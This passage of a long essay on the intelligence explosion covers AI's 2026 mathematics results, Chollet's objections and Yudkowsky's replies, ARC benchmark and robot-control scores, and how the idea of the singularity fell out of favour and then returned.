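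The formula leaves out the problem of knowing which attempt is right. A thousand attempts with one success are of little use to somebody who can't tell which one succeeded. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by giving a model real bugs to fix in open-source software, where automatic tests show whether a fix works. The model fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. On problems without an automatic test, the usual ways of choosing among the attempts stopped improving after a few hundred, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

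### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the natural place to test both objections, because if thinking faster makes a mind more able in any field, it should do so there. A proof needs no laboratory or shipping, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

During 2026, thinking faster did amount to being more intelligent, on a scale that few mathematicians had expected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The annual rate was about sixteen times the earlier single-year record of four. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with the company's internal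 Claude models.

The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows what a very large amount of fast thought can do. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In September an OpenAI system proved that a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together and that Lean confirmed the proof.

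Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the effort. The agents took about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 1,200 years to say that much, longer than the thousand years Vinge imagined for a dog's mind running at high speed.

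Factors other than speed also mattered. OpenAI launched the effort partly because its newest internal model was much better than the previous one, and partly because of a rumour that somebody had already solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI help and had their own breakthrough in August. Buckmaster has questioned whether their sessions with OpenAI's tools helped to train the model. OpenAI said that it had looked at none of their work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had improved its models. The same run used about 170 billion more tokens on other famous problems, and five Millennium problems were still open when it ended.

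Most of the year's results took far less thought. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

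Leech and colleagues put those three hours at very roughly one to twenty million tokens. Speaking that many tokens aloud, forty hours a week, would take between two weeks and ten months. This is about as long as a mathematician might spend on one paper, and much less than people had already spent on the better-known problems in the set. If these problems had only needed more hours of ordinary thought, somebody would probably have solved many of them long ago. The model must also have been better than its human predecessors at some part of the work.

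Knowing several distant fields at once is a good candidate for an ability that differs in quality and not just speed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, credits AI's results in mathematics to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer gave an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Two of OpenAI's solutions used Sauer's favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer thought the two problems could hardly be further apart and called the solutions "deeply creative". Reading everything is partly a matter of speed, since no human lifetime is long enough, so speed and quality are harder to separate here than Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind suggests.

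Counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false, made up about a fifth of the AI results that djbinder counted among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release has a similar share, 78 of 372. Patel writes that progress has leaned towards finding counterexamples, which would fit a picture of machines that win by trying everything, but these figures suggest that this view underrates the results.

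There is better evidence for a limit on choosing what to work on. People, including OpenAI's staff, chose the problems, which generations of mathematicians had already stated precisely. Patel quotes Ord as saying there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. A conjecture already specifies what would count as success, but it takes decades to see the value of a new field, as other people find uses for it.

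The practical effects have also been slow to arrive. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected some to follow if mathematicians absorbed the new ideas in all 372 solutions and built on them. That much reading proceeds at human speed unless people leave the understanding to machines as well.

### Which tasks reward speed

In software security, as in mathematics, a fast thinker can check its own work. An agent that suspects a flaw in a program can try to exploit it and see at once whether the attack succeeds. Discoveries of flaws have risen sharply, and *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI was credited on most of the additional flaws disclosed this year in cURL and OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on. The rise was generally smaller for more severe flaws, and much smaller still for flaws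 that attackers are known to have used.

Thinking faster makes a thinker more capable when it has some chance of finding the right answer, can recognise it, and doesn't have to wait long to find out. Speed doesn't help a mind that could never have produced the answer. Proofs, chess, codebreaking and much programming meet all three conditions. Medicine mostly doesn't, because results take too long, and neither does forecasting a war, where the only conclusive test is whether the war happens. Choosing a research question worth ten years of work and writing a great novel don't meet them either, because nobody has a quick and reliable test for either one. More speed still helps in these harder cases, but the gains stop early.

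In AI research, a program runs or crashes within seconds and a small experiment may finish in an hour, but testing a new training method at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A researcher who thought a million times faster than a human would finish the programming almost at once, but would then have to wait for the chips to finish.

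## Does intelligence have to be learned from an environment?

Kelly objected that experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the popular neural-network toolkit Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind gains its abilities by dealing with particular surroundings, so it can't become more able in general just by redesigning its own brain. That would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. The body, the senses and the surroundings would have to develop along with the brain.

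Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. He examined whether Chollet's arguments worked, without trying to make the whole case for an explosion.

### The octopus and the coin

Chollet's first premise was that intelligence is situational. He argued that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that neither is "general". He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when results are averaged over every possible problem.

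The theorem is true, but it has little to do with the world we live in. Aaronson was annoyed to see Chollet use it this way, because it is a trivial statement about random problems, and real problems have patterns. Yudkowsky explained the difference with a coin. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, no method of prediction helps, and after a thousand heads in a row the next flip is still fifty-fifty. But if the coin has some fixed, unknown bias, a simple rule from the eighteenth century learns it. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails,

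$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The formula gives a one-half chance of heads before any flips, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 percent. A person is more general still, because a person shown heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails soon spots the cycle, while the formula only settles on one third for heads. So some methods are more general than others in any world with patterns, even if none would work in every conceivable world.

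Chollet also asked whether a human brain put in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky agreed that even a very general learner needs some experience of a new situation, but said this might mean three days or three decades. Chollet's essay doesn't establish which. Chollet also mentioned feral children, who grow up without human company and never properly acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that children had adults around throughout human evolution, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that manages without them. An engineer might have reason to build one that does.

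### Genius and culture

Chollet's second premise was that the environment limits how intelligent anyone can become. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a small vocabulary, no writing and few intellectual challenges. If brains mattered most, he argued, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, but most of them don't.

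Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same. Nobody has one that is 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, so the careers of clever people are weak evidence of what such a brain could do. Similarly, somebody who studied only chimpanzees might notice that the cleverest ones never build rockets and conclude that no primate could reach the Moon. This seems right, but the gifted person of 10,000 years ago is still a good example of how much the same brain gains from inherited knowledge.

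The third premise builds on that. Chollet wrote that most human ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI because it takes a civilisation, and that no individual AI will be able to build an AI better than itself for the same reason.

Yudkowsky offered a counterexample that was only weeks old, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. It started with only the rules of the board game Go, played against itself for three days, and surpassed everything human players had worked out over more than two thousand years. He also cited a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Brains that communicate by speech and writing don't combine their abilities very well, so outdoing a thousand brains may not take a thousand brains' worth of computation.

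AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass a body of human culture without inheriting any of it, but it still learned from an environment. A simulated Go board reproduces the game exactly, takes very little computing power to run, and always gives the correct winner. The program played 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go this way and learning to reason or to do science. But science has no simulator that can test millions of possible discoveries and mark each one right or wrong, and much of the later argument is about how much that matters.

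Chollet's last premise was that civilisation already improves itself in a loop, yet progress has been roughly linear. He argued that physics, for example, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed badly run institutions. But he disagreed that such loops generally produce linear progress, because the world economy is also a self-improving loop and has grown exponentially. Chollet also said that mathematics was moving little faster than in 1920, but the wave of AI proofs in 2026 has made that claim out of date.

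### A definition and a test

Two years later Chollet turned the objection into something people could measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A skill is something a system has already learned, and a high level of skill can come from intelligence or just from an enormous amount of practice. Leaving out the formal machinery, his measure looks roughly like this, averaged over a range of tasks:

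$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

If one learner passes a driving test after 20 hours and another after 2,000, they have the same skill, but the first scores about a hundred times higher on this measure, provided both started out knowing equally little. The "difficulty" term raises the score when the test is unlike the practice.

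Chollet's test of this is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first into the second. The rule might be "fill in every closed shape" or "move the small object until it touches the large one". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old answers helps very little. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

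Language models did badly on ARC for years. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the first version within a $10,000 budget, and 87.5 percent with far more compute. ARC Prize has required cost figures ever since. These figures matter because systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to a survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

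The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to resist systems that win by spending more, but systems reached high scores on it in less than two years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent and that one by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 percent in December 2026. These entries run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which reached 87 percent in twelve hours on four small data-centre chips. Renting those chips for that long costs a few tens of dollars, or well under a dollar a puzzle, not counting the cost of training the model.

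ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is closer to Chollet's original argument because it gives the system surroundings to explore. The system gets a small video game with no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions it needs, compared with people playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the best verified scores of the leading models as 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. Then they jumped:

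| Model | Tested (2026) | Carrying forward only its own notes | Also keeping its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for the whole test set, or hundreds of dollars a game. People are still much cheaper, since those in the comparison group were paid about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

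### What the scores do to the objection

Astra learned games that were new to it with less experience than people needed. This is strong evidence that a machine doesn't need a long period of learning in every new setting.

The result is weaker evidence under Chollet's own definition, which divides by prior knowledge and experience. A person brings a childhood's experience to the game, while Astra has been trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. If that training counts as experience, the model is far less efficient than its action count suggests. For a loop of self-improvement, though, the action count may matter more, because all copies of a model share the same training and each can then learn new tasks quickly.

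*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of human-level AI, warns that ARC may test aptitude for only one class of abstract puzzle. ARC Prize itself doesn't count a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The next version, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

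The model is the same in both columns of the table, and only the "harness" changes, meaning the software that passes the model information and stores what it has done. Constantin (2026) made this point in the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect from letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6, keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Chollet could fairly cite these results in support of his third premise, since much of the ability lies in the tools around the model.

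But tools of this kind don't have to come from people. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, Astra wrote new tools for each game. In one maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, then added programs for fighting, predicting patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models, by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it. If a machine can build its own tools and pass them on to its copies, its reliance on tools doesn't prevent it from improving itself.

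### Checkable tasks and learning on the job

A more modern form of the objection starts from how companies now train their best models. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. AlphaGo Zero was trained in a similar way. The method works very well for proofs, software and games, where marking is automatic and costs almost nothing.

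Where no automatic test exists, developers can use human ratings or have another model grade the work against a list of criteria, but then the model may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. It therefore matters a lot whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on the others. Some of the improvement clearly carries over to tasks that look quite different, such as robotics. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five iterations. However, a copy of a picture is easy to compare with the original, and there is still little evidence that this training helps with tasks like deciding what is worth painting.

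Models also learn less from each example than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also learn by seeing and touching things and are born with abilities that evolved, but these factors probably don't explain all of the difference.

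Researchers call learning on the job continual learning. A new employee is usually much more useful after six months, because experience has changed how that person thinks. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can then learn only from its current input and from notes that it or its harness saves. Frieder's game-playing agents, for example, had no training on the test games. They tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts.

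Notes are clearly enough for a game that takes a few hours. It is much less clear whether they can replace six months of experience, since a lot of what people learn at work is hard to write down. One big advantage of notes is that anybody can copy them, while every new human has to start from scratch, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the MIRI reply.

### A mind in a strange body

In November 2026 something close to Chollet's octopus experiment took place, with a language model as the brain and a humanoid robot as the body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different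 room, lighting and layout, and started each scene with a fresh copy of those files.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

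A general learner in an unfamiliar body sometimes needs five practice episodes, and sometimes a good deal more. That is much less than one would expect from Chollet's essay for the piano, and about what one would expect for the laundry. Training a robot usually takes far more practice. A person steers it through the same task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings, as the designer of a set of humanoid challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

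A simulation is easier than a real robot, but real robots are improving quickly too. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports on a test in which models controlled two-armed robots in 16 physical tasks, attempting each thirty times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2 percent. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that ranks robot-control systems, places general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground warns that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

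How a model is connected to a body also matters. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. The models could use what the controller had learned from experience without needing that experience themselves.

### A brain in a jar

Chollet's title claimed that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but his premises show only that a system can't get far by redesigning itself with nothing to test the new design on. He called such a system a "brain in jar". Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major writer on the subject who thought such a system could get far.

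An AI system that does research in a laboratory has an environment to learn from. It can change a training method, run it and measure the outcome, and its successor can inherit the code, results and notes. In a podcast interview, François Chollet called recursive self-improvement real, but said it usually fails to explode because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He seems to accept that recursive self-improvement is possible and to question how fast it can go.

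The objection does suggest that a self-improving system would improve unevenly, fastest at skills it can practise without limit and more slowly at those it can learn only by waiting for events in the world. This unevenness might not stop the loop of self-improvement, which, as Chalmers noted, needs only one capacity that helps to produce more of itself.

Such a system might even be able to practise learning from fewer examples, since this is easy to measure by fixing the number of examples and scoring each new design. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, to find out how much today's methods can learn from so little data. An automated researcher could run thousands of similar experiments, and any improvement that also worked in large models would reduce how much experience its successors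 need.

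## Why did the singularity of the 1990s and 2000s come to look dated?

An idea can come to look dated without anybody refuting it. Its details can become outdated, as in Jules Verne's 1865 novel *From the Earth to the Moon*, in which a giant cannon in Florida shoots three men into space. A real cannon would have crushed them, but engineers found another way, and about a century later three men did set off from Florida for the Moon. Readers can also tire of an idea's tone, or stop taking it seriously because of the people and organisations they connect with it. All three happened to the Singularity between about 2000 and 2020, but only the outdated details have much bearing on whether it will happen.

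### Deadlines

The oldest deadlines, including Good's, passed unmet. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted human-level AI within three to eight years. *The End Is A.I*, a sceptical 2014 article in Popular Science, cited these misses as a reason to distrust the newer dates.

Moravec's dates kept getting later. In 1974, he later recalled, he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade he had changed this to about twenty. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain before 2010, which some later readers took for a prediction of human-level AI by then. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with human intellectual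 abilities by 2040. His forecasts slipped less than these dates suggest, because the early ones assumed huge budgets that never came, while the later ones assumed cheap computers.

The 1999 article also predicted person-sized robots with roughly the mind of a lizard by 2010. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, and robots at the level of a mouse, a monkey and finally a human would follow. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which Moravec also predicted, arrived on time, but the larger robots didn't. AI then acquired its abilities in a very different order, and in 2026 it was proving famous theorems but still couldn't put laundry into a washing machine.

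| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not", by the end of the century | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-scale hardware for $10 million before 2010 | Met in 2004, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, surprising if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI within the first third of the century | Open |
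| Moravec, 1999 | Lizard-like general-purpose robots by 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machines by 2029, the Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Vinge's deadline, a round thirty years, passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was far from superhuman, but its 2026 successors were built with much the same methods. Whether they already fulfil Vinge's forecast depends on how much of human intelligence a machine has to exceed. They outdo nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems, but people at AI companies still chose the research goals and checked the results in August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

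Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that judges can't tell its conversation from a human's. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it, with judges interviewing each candidate for two hours. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025.

The word "singularity" was least respectable in the 2010s, when hardly any of the deadlines from the 1990s and 2000s had passed, so people had other reasons for finding the idea old-fashioned.

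### Machinery that never arrived

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, tied the idea to particular technologies, and the most striking of them haven't appeared. Molecular nanotechnology, as Drexler described it, would use machines the size of molecules to build things atom by atom. Kurzweil expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to keep people alive. The Australian economist John Quiggin, reviewing the book as John Q (2005) in *Singularity draft review*, found a lot of hype about nanotechnology and little progress. He added that ordinary chip-making could now be called nanotechnology simply because its components had become so small. The bloodstream robots still hadn't appeared when Kurzweil published a sequel in 2024, and Rich's review of the sequel, *Robots in your veins*, opens with them.

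Kurzweil also expected people to upload their minds by scanning their brains in enough detail to run them as programs. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each connection changes as the brain learns.

Many enthusiasts pictured the first self-improving AI as a fairly small program that would read its own code, rewrite it and repeat the process. Yudkowsky called this a "seed AI". Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, told Popular Science that nobody who had done real coding would expect a program to compile and start "bootstrapping itself to godhood".

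Today's models are hard to improve this way for another reason. The code that trains a language model can be quite short, but the model's ability lies in billions or trillions of numbers that people can barely interpret, let alone rewrite by hand. A model can propose a better training method, but somebody has to pay for another training run to use it.

Almost nobody foresaw that companies would reach general ability by training large networks to predict human text. Vinge came oddly close in places. He wrote that people vastly underestimated the internet, but he was thinking of a network that might wake up, and the internet turned out to matter to AI mainly as a source of text. He also imagined researchers, astonished by their own success, protesting that "We were just tweaking some parameters", which is a fair description of how developers train a model.

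These mistakes do not weaken Good's argument, which needs neither nanotechnology nor uploading. Kurzweil had hoped to get the software by studying the brain, and companies got much of it another way, which affects his explanation more than his dates. Losing the small program matters more, because it could have completed a round of self-improvement in minutes. Losing nanotechnology also matters more, because machines that could build anything in hours would have answered Kelly's objection that a fast mind has to wait for events in the physical world. Without the small program and nanotechnology, a very fast explosion inside computers is still possible, but it is much harder to argue that everything else would change within days.

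The details of the critics' arguments have dated too. In 2014 Popular Science argued that the path to superhuman machines went, with few exceptions, through the human brain, and it mocked people who thought processing power could force intelligence into existence. Naam saw no trend towards general AI, only better specialised systems, such as a quiz-show computer that couldn't play chess or drive a car. A single model can now prove theorems, write software and control a robot, and companies built such models largely by using more processing power in training.

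### The rapture for nerds

The best-known insult to the Singularity is "the rapture for nerds", which the science journalist John Horgan credited to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. In the Christian belief behind the joke, the faithful rise suddenly to heaven and everyone else stays behind. Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision.

The singularity resembled a religion. Kurzweil promised an end to death, on a date that many of his readers could hope to see. An essay in the Kenyon Review took the comparison further. In its account, people would build an infinitely intelligent successor whose mind spreads through the universe, and so become the creator god of their own religion, which would need only a prophet.

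Kurzweil's habits encouraged this reading. He took a very wide range of pills and supplements every day, and believed they had kept his biological age at about 40 for fifteen years. John Quiggin thought Kurzweil, who was 57, looked in his early fifties on the dust jacket. Quiggin also reported that most bloggers had laughed at the idea. Daniel Davies, for example, mocked Kurzweil's predictions by accepting them all and adding that everyone would get a pony.

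Although others mocked the book, The Wall Street Journal published a favorable review in 2005 that called much of it "closely argued". The reviewer quoted the review in Hot Air's *Is The Singularity Here?* (2026).

A more serious criticism is that forecasters choose dates to suit themselves. Kelly suggested in 2007 that people tend to date the arrival of a technology that could save them to just before they expect to die. Two researchers tested this in 2012 against 95 dated AI forecasts and found no sign of it, although more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away.

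The comparison with religion explains why somebody might want the Singularity to be true, but a wish to live forever is not evidence about how well one program can design another. The comparison also fits Kurzweil much better than the others. Vinge thought that humanity could become physically extinct, and he was uneasy even about the best case. He wrote that a mind that never grew would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had been.

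The cheerfulness has dated more than the religious tone. Hibbard (2005) already complained in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that the book covered the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but not those of AI. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026), who had been at a protest for AI regulation the day before, found that this sentence "reads very differently now".

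### Quiggin's knife-edge

After the jokes, John Q made an economic argument that has aged better than most of the book. He asked what happens to total spending on computing as computing gets cheaper. This depends on the elasticity of demand, $e$, which is roughly the percentage by which people increase their use when the price falls by one percent. If $e$ stays constant and the price is $p$, then

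$$\text{spending} \propto p^{\,1-e}$$

Under Moore's law, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years. Over that time, spending on it falls by half if $e$ is 0.9, doubles if $e$ is 1.1, and grows about thirtyfold if $e$ is 1.5. If $e$ is below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If $e$ is above one, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then starts to grow at the pace of computing. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth stays steady only if $e$ is very close to one.

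He thought the true value was a bit above one. He concluded that the Singularity was "still best considered as science fiction", but he wouldn't rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in October, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, after finding it with AI, which he described as an improved Google. He was surprised that he had written it as long ago as 2005, and remarked that nearly all the latest claims about AI had already been around then. He wrote in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. Quiggin (2026) posted the review again in late November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and asked whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for all the new data centres. He found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and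 mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but thought nobody could be sure.

### The movement and its words

The word "singularity" got many of its associations from the extropians, a small movement that gathered around a magazine started in 1988, and later around the mailing list where Yudkowsky and Finney argued about the four-year series. Extropians tended to favour free markets, life extension and cryonics, which is freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 1991 one of them, Mark Potts, coined "Singularitarian" for a person who believes in the Singularity. The word later came to mean somebody who works to bring the Singularity about.

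Yudkowsky set out the principles of this outlook in 2000 and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the same year, hoping to speed up the Singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to make it benevolent.

The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Horgan (2025) recalls in *The Singularity Cult* that he debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit in front of hundreds of "true believers" and reminded them that science still couldn't explain how brains make minds. Not all the speakers were on the fringe of AI research. Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit, the year he co-founded DeepMind, and through the summit he met Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first big investors.

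Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, opened at a NASA research centre in 2009. It granted no ordinary degrees and taught entrepreneurs and executives about rapidly improving technologies, which is closer to accelerating change than to Good's loop. In December 2012 it took over the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

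In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that "singularity" had acquired too many meanings and an air of techno-utopianism. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", a word he had used since the 1990s. The new terms reached people whom the old one had put off. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk, argued against the idea but took it seriously because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many Silicon Valley investors found it persuasive.

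AI companies preferred the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to "singularity". Researchers had used it since the early 2000s to distinguish their goal from programs that do only one thing. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company could put that goal in its mission statement without evoking the promise of eternal life associated with the singularity.

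Most of the ideas and some of the suspicion survived the change of words. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) reviews a recent book by Adam Becker that begins its critique with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality.

### The word returns

The heads of the AI companies have revived the word "singularity". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described a singularity that happens "bit by bit", in which each wonder soon becomes routine, and he expected people in the 2030s still to love their families and swim in lakes. He also predicted that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that year's results in mathematics have borne him out. This gradual singularity is closer to Kurzweil's smooth curves than to Vinge's Singularity,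 which is supposed to make such forecasts impossible.

Musk followed in January 2026, as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. On a podcast with Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). In May, Hassabis ended Google's annual product show by saying we are in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the team had argued over the line beforehand and that he takes "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios.

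Altman has been inconsistent about when the singularity begins. In 2025 he said that humanity had passed the event horizon, in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", and in December that humanity was on the eve of it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus objected that nobody knows what the word means and that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. These executives have an interest in sounding momentous because their companies need enormous investments. Horgan used to find the Singularity "cult" funny but now finds it frightening.

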